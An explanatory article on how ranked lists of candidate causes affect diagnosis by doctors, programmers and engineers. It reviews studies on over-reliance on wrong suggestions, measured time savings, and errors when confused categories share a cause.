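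When a tool covers more causes, its lists omit the true cause less often, but operators could also become less alert to the omissions. An operator whose tool has been right 20 times in a row has little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

### Who accepts wrong suggestions?

Several larger experiments have tested how people respond to a single wrong suggestion, which is equivalent to a one-item list that omits the true cause. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI model's answer, which was right for ten and wrong for two. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

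When people saw only the model's answer and its confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points if the model was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong. When a language model also explained the answer in words, people followed the model more closely in both cases, and the gain grew to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1. By the formula above, the model had to be right about 63% of the time to help people without an explanation and 61% with one, so the explanation barely changed the break-even point.

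The same researchers asked 153 primary care physicians to name up to three diagnoses for photographs of a wider range of skin conditions. Wrong suggestions barely affected their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says this is because clinicians check the model against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use its explanation to form an opinion.

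That may be true, but another explanation is that the physicians had few correct answers to lose. Without help, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, while the public were right about 70% of the time on an easier task with two options. Xu and colleagues say that the two studies aren't directly comparable. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the physicians' task. They relied on the model more than the physicians did, which suggests that expertise offers some protection.

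MIT Media Lab's *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease when looking at images* reports a similar result from an earlier skin study, in which doctors rarely adopted incorrect suggestions. The researcher Matthew Groh thinks this is because they won't accept a disease they have already ruled out. If so, the protection depends on doctors knowing enough to rule out the wrong candidate, and they could still accept a plausible one.

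*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists fared much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions, but the wrong ones evidently misled even experts.

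A wrong suggestion can be harder to reject when it seems to be backed by evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with citations and could change their own. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

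This looks like the technician who hears every knock as a bearing fault. But the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have called a citation supportive because the system had already persuaded them. They also benefited overall, correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones after seeing the system's answers.

### Is a warning enough?

An obvious remedy is to warn operators that the list may be incomplete. Kämmer and colleagues told the students that the list wouldn't necessarily contain the right diagnosis, but an incomplete list still raised confidence without raising accuracy. However, every student with a list received the warning, so we don't know how they would have done without it, and it may have prevented a larger loss.

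Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians given suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes did significantly worse than those given suggestions without errors. This shows that trained physicians missed some of the errors, but the trial had no comparison group without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better alone.

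Showing the model's reasoning doesn't seem to help much. Yu and colleagues asked 28 physicians to diagnose five rare blood diseases, first unaided, then with a language model's list of ten diagnoses, and finally with its reasoning as well. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians rarely improved at either later step. This is unsurprising, since improving meant reaching a diagnosis the model hadn't suggested. Yu and colleagues counted unchanged and worsened answers together, so the result doesn't show how often an incomplete list made a diagnosis worse.

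A more basic weakness of a general warning is that it doesn't identify the bad lists. A technician who knows that one list in five omits the true fault still can't tell which ones do. If they trust every list less, they may make fewer commission errors but more omission errors.

A warning tied to the individual case would be more useful. One possible signal is how much the list overlaps with another program's list. In a 2023 study by Harada and colleagues, the history-taking system's list contained the final diagnosis in 20% of cases when the two lists had no diagnoses in common, and in 78% when they shared five. A hospital could flag lists with little overlap, though it should first test whether the flag changes what physicians do.

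Operators could also form their own view before they see the list. When physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues saw the model's answer and a written explanation first, the share who were right only when the model was right rose by 19 percentage points, though average final accuracy was no different. But the internists who listed their own diagnoses before consulting AMIE tended to stick to them.

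The best protection with the pump may be to run it before closing the job. If it still vibrates with a new bearing, the technician knows something else is wrong, whatever the classifier listed. Physicians rarely get an answer that fast. In the 16 cases of diagnostic error that Kawamura and colleagues found, the median time from first visit to final diagnosis was three days.

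## Do short lists save time in practice?

Claims that a diagnostic tool saves time are based on three kinds of evidence. Some researchers time people working with and without a list. Others time the software as it runs its own checks. Others estimate the saving, without timing anyone, from top-k accuracy and an assumed time to check each candidate.

The only direct way to tell whether a short list helps operators finish sooner is to time them. Machine time doesn't include the time a technician spends reading the result and opening the pump, and an estimate misses whatever its author didn't think of, such as technicians ignoring the order of the list.

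### Programmers with lists of suspect lines

Software debugging has the longest record of timing people as they work from a ranked list of possible causes. When a program fails a test, a fault-localisation tool ranks its lines of code, placing a line high if failing tests run it and passing tests mostly don't. In theory, the programmer starts at the top and works down.

*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested whether a list of candidate causes saved time for students at Georgia Tech. In the main experiment, 24 students had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs, one in a Tetris game and one in NanoXML, a library that reads XML files. One group had the list for Tetris and the other had it for NanoXML. The Tetris bug took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. The NanoXML bug took an average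 of 20 minutes 16 seconds with the list and 22 minutes 30 seconds without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

The ten students who fixed both bugs seemed to benefit from the list on Tetris, taking 8:51 with it and 14:28 without it. But Parnin and Orso picked these students based on their results in the same experiment, so this is weak evidence that lists help experts.

The lists weren't short, either. The faulty line was seventh for Tetris and 83rd for NanoXML. In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the Tetris line down to 35th for one group and the NanoXML line up to 16th. Neither change had a clear effect, though an effect could easily go undetected in such small groups. Four students got around the Tetris change by opening the third line on the list, which was in the same function as the bug. Evidently, a wrong suggestion can be a good place to start if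 it is close to the fault.

Students often kept searching after they reached the faulty line. Ten students in the main experiment opened it from the list, and only one then stopped using the list. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. They either didn't recognise the line as the cause or needed to see more of the program to understand it.

In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) got a much better result with 36 professional programmers, who each tried to fix four of 16 real bugs. A third of the programmers had no list. The others had lists of ten suspect lines, with the faulty line among the first five for one group and among the last five for the other.

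| | Fault in places 1–5 | Fault in places 6–10 | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| Average time per successful fix | 11.4 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 26.5 minutes |

Measured human time fell by 57% with the better lists and 38% with the worse ones. The true savings may be larger, because the averages leave out failed attempts, and 11 of the 15 failures were in the group without a list.

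Other features of the experiment favoured the lists. Xia and colleagues made each list by picking random lines from the code that had run and adding the faulty one. Every list therefore contained the fault, and the other nine lines may have been easier to dismiss than the wrong lines a real tool would pick. The programmers also got only a failing test, with no description of the bug, so those without a list had little information to work from.

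One of the bugs shows how a list can help. A statistics function gave wrong answers because it halved a number using integer division, which drops any fraction. None of the three programmers without a list fixed it. One suspected a loss of precision but couldn't tell which of the many calculations was responsible. All three with the better list fixed it, in 7 to 16 minutes, because the mistake was easy to see once they were looking at the right line.

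The times also allow a rough estimate of how much of the job a list can't shorten. On average, the faulty line should have been about third on the better lists and eighth on the worse ones. Programmers with the worse lists took five minutes longer, or about a minute for each extra place. At that rate, programmers with the better lists took about three minutes to reach the faulty line and spent the other eight minutes on everything else. The true split may differ, since only 8 of the 24 people with lists went through the first six entries in order.

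*A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) helps explain the other eight minutes. The study found that developers reproduce the failure, build a mental model of the relevant code, write a fix and confirm that it works. A short list of candidate causes mostly helps with the second step.

### Later experiments disagree

*Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization* (de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 26 people each did two debugging tasks, one with a ranked list and one without. Twelve found the bug with the list and five without it. Those who succeeded took 22% less time with the list, but the difference could have been due to chance.

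Comparing the times of only successful attempts can hide part of a list's benefit. If the list helps slower programmers find a bug they would otherwise have given up on, their long times are included only in the average with the list.

De Souza and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, all of which measured how long people took. In one by Gouveia and others, all 20 people with a list found the bug, compared with 7 of 20 without one, and the people with the list were faster. Horváth and others found that an interactive list saved time but didn't help people find more bugs. In the largest experiment, 207 participants looked for bugs researchers had planted in short programs. The list tended to slow them down, even when it ranked the fault near the top.

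Some newer tools help the programmer check each suspect. *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes one that shows a suspicious step in the program with its input and output. The programmer says whether the output is right, and the tool updates its estimate of where the bug is. De Souza and colleagues report that all 24 participants found their bugs with this tool and were faster than without it.

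*Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) studied lists of possible bug fixes. Participants had 20 minutes to fix each bug, either by inspecting the proposed fixes or by using a tool that compared how the program ran. Participants who used the tool spent about a third less time debugging. A list of pump faults could likewise include the quickest way to check each one.

*Time Travel* (2025) reports a time saving of 45.6%, which is harder to interpret. The tool is a language model that searches a program's history for the change that introduced a bug and shows the developer the relevant code. Seven developers each worked on one bug by hand and a different one with the tool. With so few people, a couple of unusually hard bugs could account for much of the difference.

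### When the tool gets the details wrong

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tests DEFault++, a classifier for faults in transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. These faults can be hard to trace because training often finishes without an error message. DEFault++ predicts which component is faulty and then a root cause within it.

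In the study, 21 developers read descriptions of four real faults and chose a repair for each. They had the classifier's diagnosis for two of the faults and only the logs and other evidence for the remaining two. They chose the right repair in 35 of 42 answers with the diagnosis (83.3%) and in 24 of 42 without it (57.1%).

The study doesn't show whether the developers were faster. Jahan and colleagues asked them to estimate how long they took, but treated the answers as a measure of perceived effort and reported no results for time. The developers also chose repairs from written descriptions instead of working on live code. Most of them did agree that the diagnosis was easy to understand and helped them decide on a repair.

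For three of the four faults in the study, DEFault++ identified the right component but the wrong root cause. Developers still chose the right repair for these faults in 26 of 33 answers (79%) with the diagnosis, compared with 16 of 30 (53%) without it. DEFault++ recognises only two to five root causes for each component, so identifying the right component narrows the search about as much as a short list would.

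Jahan and colleagues tried DEFault++ on 11 real faults, and it named the right component for eight of them. All four faults in the developer study came from those eight, so none of the developers saw a diagnosis with the wrong component. In practice, such a diagnosis could send a developer to the wrong part of the model.

The diagnosis also made developers more confident, even where it helped them less. For one of the faults for which the diagnosis gave the wrong root cause, accuracy was 67% with the diagnosis and 56% without it, and average confidence was 4.1 out of 5 with it and 3.3 without it.

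### Three hours or ten minutes

Uber reports a much larger saving. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deliberately makes background services fail while an AI agent tries to use the company's apps, for example to request a ride. If the agent can't finish, a second tool ranks the app's network requests by how likely each is to be the cause. A request ranks higher if it returned a server error, rarely occurs in successful runs, involves an important service and is closely related to the screen that failed.

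The tool ranked the true cause first in 50% of cases, in the top three in 71% and in the top five in 88%. Marcano and colleagues expected engineers using it to find the cause in about 10 minutes, compared with the roughly three hours they had seen engineers spend without it.

The three-hour figure comes from informal observation of how long people took. The ten-minute figure is a projection based on five runs of the tool at about two minutes each. It doesn't include the time an engineer needs to check each candidate, or account for the 12% of cases in which the true cause isn't among the first five.

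The projection leaves out the cases where the list misses the cause. Suppose that in those cases the engineer spends the ten minutes and then the usual three hours. The average is then 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 190 = 32 minutes. If each candidate also takes ten minutes to check, and the engineer follows the ranking, that adds about 24 minutes, for a total of 56. This would still save more than two-thirds of the time. The projection is too optimistic, but because the usual three hours is so long, the tool probably does save much of it.

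Reports from after the launch are consistent with this. According to Marcano and colleagues, people without special expertise say they can now find a cause in under five minutes of their own time, though this is self-reported and there was no controlled comparison. Before the tool existed, only 10 to 15 engineers at the company knew its services well enough to do this work. Letting other people do it may be worth more than making those engineers faster.

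Even with faster diagnosis, the median problem took 64 days to resolve. Teams could put these problems off because customers hadn't yet run into them, and an engineer might still have to review hundreds of network requests to design a lasting fix.

### Nine minutes of machine time

*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 63.4% cut in verification time. The system it describes diagnoses failures in the cloud computers that Microsoft customers use to train and run AI models. A language model proposes possible causes, and the system runs test scripts for the most likely ones first. Verification took an average of 304 seconds, compared with 830 seconds for a system that ran every available script in sequence.

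Both figures are machine time. Yang and colleagues timed the scripts and data collection on a single machine, without an engineer. Still, the comparison shows that trying likely causes first saves time, as the expected-checks formula predicts.

The saving is just under nine minutes, while the median incident in Microsoft's records took 52.5 hours to bring under control. TSGuard could save far more if customers used it for its main purpose, which is to find their own mistakes without waiting for Microsoft's engineers. But the evaluation used old incident records and didn't measure how long customers waited.

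TSGuard failed to diagnose 28 of the test incidents, or about 13.5%, and these had taken Microsoft a mean of 164 hours, compared with 83 hours for all incidents. If the test incidents are typical, the 13.5% account for about 27% of the total hours. An estimate based only on accuracy would leave this out, because it treats missed incidents as no longer than the others. The 12% that Uber's tool misses could also take longer than average.

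### Evidence that helps when every hypothesis is wrong

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that investigates software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An investigation often starts with a brief report and several gigabytes of recordings. The system condenses the recordings into a timeline of relevant events. Several AI agents then use the timeline to propose causes, which the system ranks.

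Two engineers who knew the software compared the system's first three hypotheses for each of 12 past incidents with the fix that had solved the problem. One engineer accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents, a top-3 accuracy of 75%, and the other did so in only four, or 33%. An estimate of time saved would vary just as widely depending on who judged the hypotheses.

In three incidents, neither engineer accepted any of the hypotheses. In two of these, both still judged that the timeline narrowed the search to the right area. Neither engineer said any of the 12 timelines would have misled them.

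These are opinions about usefulness, and Seegers and colleagues didn't time anyone. The engineers also knew the answer before they read the timeline, which makes it much easier to spot the events that matter. Even so, a timeline could save time when the list omits the real fault. After ruling out all three candidates, the pump technician has to search the other nine faults, and a record of what happened just before the breakdown might show which to try first.

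### Why some lists save time and others don't

The three laboratory studies described earlier give no reason to expect short lists to save time. Cresswell and colleagues found no consistent effect on speed. People with lists took longer in the experiments by Kämmer and colleagues and by Harada and colleagues, although the difference in Harada and colleagues' experiment could be due to chance.

In those studies, people already had the photograph or case history, or could order a test with a click. Much of the work was reading the candidates and choosing between them, and a list gave them more to consider. The professional programmers, by contrast, were working with programs of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Checking a suspect line meant running the program and inspecting it at that point, so a list of ten lines spared them a long search.

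The debugging experiments roughly fit this explanation:

| Experiment | Lines of code per program | Effect of the list on time |
|---|---|---|
| 207 participants, planted bugs | Up to 500 | Slower |
| Parnin and Orso | 2,400 and 4,400 | No clear difference |
| Gouveia and others | 17,400 | Faster |
| Xia and colleagues | 22,000 to 96,000 | Faster |

Someone can read a program of a few hundred lines from start to finish, so a list of suspects may only be a distraction. But the studies differed in more than program size. Xia and colleagues tested professionals and guaranteed that the fault was in the top ten, while Parnin and Orso tested students and ranked one of the faults 83rd. An experiment that gave the same people equally good lists for small and large programs would better test the effect of size.

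A list should therefore save the most time when there are many possible causes and each takes a long time to check. It is likely to add time when the operator can check the evidence almost as quickly as read the list. The pump is closer to the first case, since one wasted check of the bearing takes 90 minutes.

A short list can shorten only the search for a fault. If a technician usually spends 40 minutes finding the fault and three hours repairing it, even a perfect list would cut the total time by less than a fifth.

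## What goes wrong when the confused categories share a cause?

The calculations for the pump treated its twelve faults as separate possibilities, but faults are often related. If the ground under the pump sinks, it can pull the shaft out of line, and the misaligned shaft then wears out the bearing. A list with "worn bearing" first and "misaligned shaft" second names two results of the same problem. A technician who replaces only the bearing will soon have to replace it again.

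A confusion matrix shows which categories a classifier mixes up but not why. Confusion often arises because different causes can leave the same symptoms, one fault can produce several symptoms that each have their own category, category definitions can overlap, or two faults can be present at once. A team needs to know which reason applies before it changes anything. For example, merging two categories helps when they mean nearly the same thing but does harm when they need different repairs.

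### Different causes with the same symptoms

Some Wi-Fi faults look identical to the user. A hidden-node fault occurs when two devices that can't detect each other transmit to the same access point at the same time and their signals collide. A poor link is a radio connection that has deteriorated. Both faults slow the connection and increase delays. Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested several diagnostic tools on 118 cases from a physical test network in *PropLLM* (2026). BiAn, the best of the existing tools, chose the wrong category in 15 cases, and nine of those errors fell within four pairs of easily confused categories.

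In test engineering, an ambiguity group is a set of possible causes that the available measurements can't tell apart. *FDG* (2021) defines it for software as a set of program elements, such as lines of code, that exactly the same tests run. In its example, two of the five elements ran in both failed tests but not in the one test that passed, so both are leading candidates for the fault. A fault-localisation tool that relies on these test results gives them the same score because the evidence for each is identical, and a better scoring formula wouldn't break the tie. Separating them requires a new test that runs one without the other.

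The measurements can also leave open how many components have failed. *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (2014) describes an ambiguity group of four components in a circuit that subtracts binary numbers. One diagnosis explains the circuit's output, and would still explain it if three other components were considered faulty instead of healthy.

Engineers can reliably tell faults apart only if different sets of faults produce different patterns of test results. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) gives an example with six possible failures and two tests, both of which have failed. Five combinations of failures fit that result, so the tests alone can't identify which one occurred. One combination involves two failures and the others involve more, so an engineer who knows that at most two things are broken can identify them.

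The members of an ambiguity group have similar scores on a candidate list, and any difference mostly reflects how common each cause was in past cases. A list of fixed length can therefore split a group for no good reason. If the third and fourth faults on the pump's ranking produce the same sensor readings and score 0.11 and 0.10, a list of three keeps one and drops the other. It would be better to show them as a pair, or to send the case to someone who can deal with either.

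### One fault with several symptoms

*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) describes an online shop made up of many small services. When the shipping service is slow, the checkout and the front page also slow down because they depend on it. A classifier with a category for each service might list all three, although only shipping needs repair. With a longer chain of services, a list of three could contain only symptoms and omit the real cause.

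The biggest symptom often appears away from its source. Lee and colleagues studied a banking system with 136 deliberately caused incidents. The true cause was among the candidates in 99% of incidents but had the highest anomaly score in only 8%. Routine fluctuations were part of the reason. In one program, memory use rises and falls every five minutes as it clears out old data, and the standard method flagged this as abnormal in 97% of periods when nothing was wrong.

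The same paper examines FoundRoot-14B, a language model trained to rank the components of a computer system as possible causes. In 72% of its diagnoses, the first answer was the component with the most anomalous readings. The first answer was right in 83% of incidents where that component was the cause and in none of the others. The model was therefore wrong whenever it put a different component first, and a rule that always chose the most anomalous component would have been right more often. These figures cover only the first answer, so FoundRoot's lower-ranked candidates may have included many of the causes it missed.

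Knowing how faults spread doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Lee and colleagues also examined 640 diagnoses by Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model. In every diagnosis, the model considered how faults pass between components, but in 68% its final answer departed from that analysis. In 76%, it justified its choice by pointing to a large anomaly score.

### Categories with overlapping definitions

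People also confuse categories when the boundary between them is unclear. Goruslu (2026), in *Learning from Past Mistakes*, sorted 374 software defects from a large company into 11 types of failure and 18 origins. A senior manager who hadn't helped design the categories then relabelled 55 of the defects without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed on the type of failure for 85% of these defects and on the origin for 80%.

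Most of the disagreements involved neighbouring categories, such as failing to store data and failing to retrieve it. If a user saves a record and later can't find it, either category seems reasonable. The manager also often disagreed with the original labels about whether a defect came from the main program code or the database.

Such disagreements limit a classifier's measured accuracy. One that reproduced the manager's choices perfectly would score only 80% against the original labels for origins, and many of its supposed errors would be differences in definition. When two categories on a candidate list mean nearly the same thing, the classifier splits the probability between them, and they take up two places.

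Goruslu reduced the overlap with a fixed order of questions. If the program crashed or reported a runtime error, the defect counted as a crash. If the program did nothing, the defect counted as a function that failed to run. A more specific category applied only if neither was true. This makes labelling more consistent, but a clearly defined category can still be a poor guide to the repair, because a crash may come from faulty code, a badly designed database or a wrong setting.

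### Two faults at once

Most classifiers are designed to give each case one cause, so their scores add up to 100%. If a pump has both a worn bearing and a blocked inlet, the two faults split that total and look like alternatives. A technician who finds the worn bearing may then rule out the blocked inlet, although finding one fault is little evidence for or against the other.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested diagnosis in a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Ten of the 20 scenarios involved two or three faults. The paper compared a rule-based method with two language models, and all three put at least one true fault among their first three candidates in every scenario.

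Each list included at least one true fault, but the 20 scenarios contained 33 faults in total. That guarantees only 20 of the 33, or about 61%, and Vyas and Mercangöz don't report how many of the other 13 were on the lists. Some of those 13 may not have started when the lists were made, because each list dates from the moment the monitoring system first confirmed a problem, and in nine of the ten scenarios with several faults, the faults began between one and five minutes apart. The operator of a real plant would need a new list as conditions changed.

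Finding one of the faults may not be enough to keep the plant safe. In one scenario, a pump stopped and the condenser, which turns vapour back into liquid, lost cooling. Starting the spare pump makes up for the stopped one. But in all four scenarios with lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its safety limits.

Some software defects also need two repairs. Goruslu describes a document that wouldn't save because the screen sent the wrong information and the saving routine used the wrong identifier. Correcting only one of these might not have fixed the problem. Such cases were uncommon. The 374 defects had 389 origins in total, so at most 15 defects (4%) had more than one.

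### How a shared cause distorts the ranking

Suppose a classifier has four labels, two of which, A1 and A2, result from the same cause:

| Label | Probability | Underlying cause |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.35 | A |
| A2 | 0.33 | A |
| B | 0.20 | B |
| C | 0.12 | C |

The two most probable labels cover 68% of cases, but both correspond to cause A. Listing the two most probable causes, A and B, covers 0.35 + 0.33 + 0.20 = 88% of cases, which would take three labels.

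The first guess can also be misleading. Suppose labels A1 and A2 share cause A, and the classifier gives A1 a probability of 0.30, A2 0.28 and B 0.32. It ranks B first, even though cause A has a probability of 0.58, nearly twice that of B. Dividing one cause into several labels can put a less likely cause first, and this becomes more likely as developers divide the cause more finely.

Adding the probabilities is correct only if A1 and A2 never apply to the same case and always result from A. If they can apply together, A's probability could be as low as 0.30. If they sometimes have other causes, the team should multiply each label's probability by the share of its past cases that A caused. In the second example, A stays ahead of B as long as it causes more than 55% of the A1 and A2 cases, because 0.32 ÷ 0.58 is about 0.55.

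A shared cause can also shorten the search. If the technician checks the four labels in the table in order, finding the right one takes 0.35 × 1 + 0.33 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.12 × 4 = 2.09 checks on average. If one check can show whether A is present, checking the causes A, B and C in order takes 0.68 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.12 × 3 = 1.44 checks. For the pump, that one check might be putting a level on the base before opening anything.

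### How related candidates mislead the operator

Related candidates can look like independent support for the same conclusion. If the pump's list contains a worn bearing, a misaligned shaft and a loose mounting bolt, the technician may feel sure that the problem is mechanical because all three candidates are mechanical faults. But all three may have high scores because of readings from one vibration sensor. If that sensor has come loose, all three may be wrong.

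The same goes for alarms. In the simulated chemical plant, stopping the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column raises the temperature there and makes the product less pure. An operator might count the high temperature and the impure product as separate evidence, although both follow from the stopped pump.

A list of related candidates also offers less protection than its length suggests. In the table above, any evidence that rules out cause A removes both A1 and A2. The probability of B then rises to 0.20 ÷ 0.32, or about 63%, and a technician who checks A2 as the next option is wasting time.

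The opposite mistake is to rule out the shared cause too soon. Suppose the technician checks only for A1 and finds it absent. Cause A could still be present as A2, with a probability of 0.33 ÷ 0.65, or about 51%. B's probability is now 31% and C's is 18%, so if the technician rules out A, he or she discards the most likely cause. In the pump example, a sound bearing doesn't show that the ground is level, because the bearing may not have worn out yet.

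Operators can avoid both mistakes if the tool shows what each check rules out. A message such as "Bearing OK, still check alignment" is more useful than a tick next to one of three candidate causes.

### When the confusion does little harm

If the confused categories need the same repair, it hardly matters which one the classifier chooses. Suppose its first guess is right in 60 breakdowns out of 100, and 30 of the 40 errors are between categories with the same repair. Its first guess then leads to the right repair in 90 breakdowns. If the repairs differ in all 40, the figure stays at 60. In general:

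repair-level accuracy = (right category + wrong category with the right repair) ÷ all cases

A team that measures only top-1 accuracy could reject a tool that would nearly always lead to the right repair. In the transformer-fault study, developers usually chose the right repair even when the tool named the wrong root cause within the right component. Repair-level accuracy needs its own baseline, though, because if 80% of breakdowns need the same repair, always recommending that repair scores 80%.

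A repair can also work when the diagnosis is wrong. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents simulated networks of 20 genes, each with a hidden fault. The agents could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and watch what happened. They then had to name the fault and choose a treatment. On 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored normal behaviour every time, but Opus identified the fault in only 55% of the networks and Sonnet in 35%. An agent could often succeed by changing a gene downstream of the fault, which made up for the fault without removing it.

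For a pump, that difference may appear only later. A new bearing will stop the vibration on the day of the repair, even if the ground has sunk. The team should therefore count a repair as right only if the same problem does not return within a reasonable time, and should look for pumps that keep returning for repair with a different label.

Similar symptoms can also need quite different repairs. Most of the wrong first guesses in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant came from faults that looked alike early on. For example, a restricted gas vent looked like a pressure sensor with a false reading, but replacing the sensor would not clear the vent. Two of the software defects in Goruslu's study produced error messages, but fixing one meant adding a missing row to a database table, while fixing the other meant adding a missing component of the database software. Combining such categories would make the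 classifier look better without helping anyone fix the problem.

### Merging categories and listing causes

Merging two categories is the simplest remedy when their definitions overlap or their repairs are the same. If a team then rescores the classifier's old answers, measured accuracy can only stay the same or rise. It would reach 100% with a single category, so the rise doesn't prove the tool has become more useful.

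Merging also hides detail that someone may need. In Goruslu's study, 68% of defect origins were coding errors. Of these, 112 were in back-end program logic, 67 in database code and 86 in the user interface. A senior technical manager said this breakdown showed the company where to focus its code reviews. But people often disagreed about whether a defect belonged to the program code or the database. Merging those categories would have made the labels more consistent but less useful for deciding which code to review.

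A team can keep the detailed labels and still list the causes. For the table above, the first entry would read "cause A, 68% (A1 or A2)". If the tool uses conformal prediction, replacing each label on a finished list with its cause can't reduce coverage, because a list that included the true label will now include the true cause, but the list may be longer than necessary. Recalculating the threshold from the causes' combined scores would meet the original coverage target directly, usually with shorter lists.

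All this requires someone to know which labels share a cause. A mistake in that mapping gives some causes too much probability and others too little. If only a third of misaligned shafts result from sunken ground but the list attributes all of them to it, technicians will inspect the ground too often.

Sometimes the shared cause isn't among the classifier's labels. The team can add "sunken ground" as a new category, but the classifier will have few or no cases to learn from, because technicians filed the old ones under bearings and shafts. The team could look for these among pumps that failed twice within a few months. In the meantime, the tool could show a fixed reminder to check the base whenever bearings and shafts both score highly.

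Adding a candidate doesn't help if the classifier ranks it too low. In the banking system, the true cause was nearly always already a candidate. Lee and colleagues therefore gave their model information on how often each signal looks abnormal when nothing is wrong, and listed components with unusual signals first. They also trained it to favor diagnoses that had led to correct answers. The model was fully correct on 48.7% of the banking incidents, compared with 18.5% for an earlier system based on a larger model.

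None of these remedies deals well with two faults at once. To handle that case, the classifier should score each fault separately, as present or absent, so that both can have high probabilities. The operator also has to keep checking for a second fault after finding the first.

### Choosing a check that separates the candidates

If the candidates need different repairs, the operator needs a check whose result depends on which candidate is right. In one of the Wi-Fi cases, two devices reported slow connections, and BiAn diagnosed a poor link. Wu and colleagues' system, PropLLM, works backwards through the network and looks up evidence at each device. It found that the access point was resending data at 3.2 times the normal rate while its signal strength was normal. A poor link would have weakened the signal, so the devices' transmissions had to be colliding, which the alarms from the users'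 devices couldn't have shown.

PropLLM made ten errors on the 118 test cases, compared with BiAn's 15. The difference is small, but the improvement was where Wu and colleagues expected it, on the five most easily confused pairs. PropLLM made four errors on those pairs, fewer than half as many as BiAn.

When several checks are available, it usually helps to choose one that divides the remaining candidates evenly. *Automatically Learning a Precise Measurement for Fault Diagnosis Capability of Test Cases* (2025) applies this idea to software tests and prioritizes the largest ambiguity groups. If eight causes are equally likely, a check that separates them into two groups of four always leaves four, while one that separates a single cause from the other seven leaves an average of 6.25 (1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 7). If some causes are more likely than others, the operator should try to divide the probability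 evenly, while also considering how long each check takes.

Some ambiguities can't be resolved. Because Gogleva and colleagues built their gene networks, they could calculate the result of every possible experiment. In 14 of 60 networks, only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms. In another 39, other faults fitted too, but available experiments could rule them out. In the remaining seven, at least one wrong explanation would have fitted the results of every experiment the agents could run. The team responsible for a real machine usually can't calculate this, so it may not know whether a better check exists.

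Having the right evidence didn't guarantee the right diagnosis either. The seven language models in the study chose discriminating experiments only slightly more often than chance (24.1% of experiments versus 19.2%). They still ran at least one in 91% of the sessions where this was possible, but they identified the fault in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of earlier experiments to find out where the reasoning failed. When the record came with two possible causes and the result each predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly in 88% to 100% of cases. Without those predictions, they were right in 51% to 74%. They could find and interpret the decisive result, but they had trouble working out what each cause should have produced.

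A tool could supply this missing step by printing the expected results next to each check. For the Wi-Fi fault, it could print "signal normal: collisions; signal weak: poor link". The experiment tested AI models that are no longer the best available, and it didn't test people. But an operator under time pressure might well have the same trouble, and adding the expected results takes little effort.

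The expected results must also differ by more than the measurement error. When two causes would produce almost the same result, the models tended to choose the numerically closer one instead of answering that the experiment couldn't distinguish them. They answered correctly in only 30% to 53% of these cases. If a bearing fault would heat the pump to 71 degrees and a shaft fault to 72, a thermometer accurate to two degrees can't show which fault is present.

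For bearings, physics provides a check on the classifier's answer. A damaged bearing produces pulses at a rate engineers can calculate from its dimensions and the shaft speed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, trained a network to name the fault and estimate the pulse rate from the vibrations. A large gap between the estimated and calculated rates suggests that the diagnosis is wrong. When one wrong and one right diagnosis were picked at random, the wrong one had the larger gap 97.0% of the time on one dataset and 87.1% on another.

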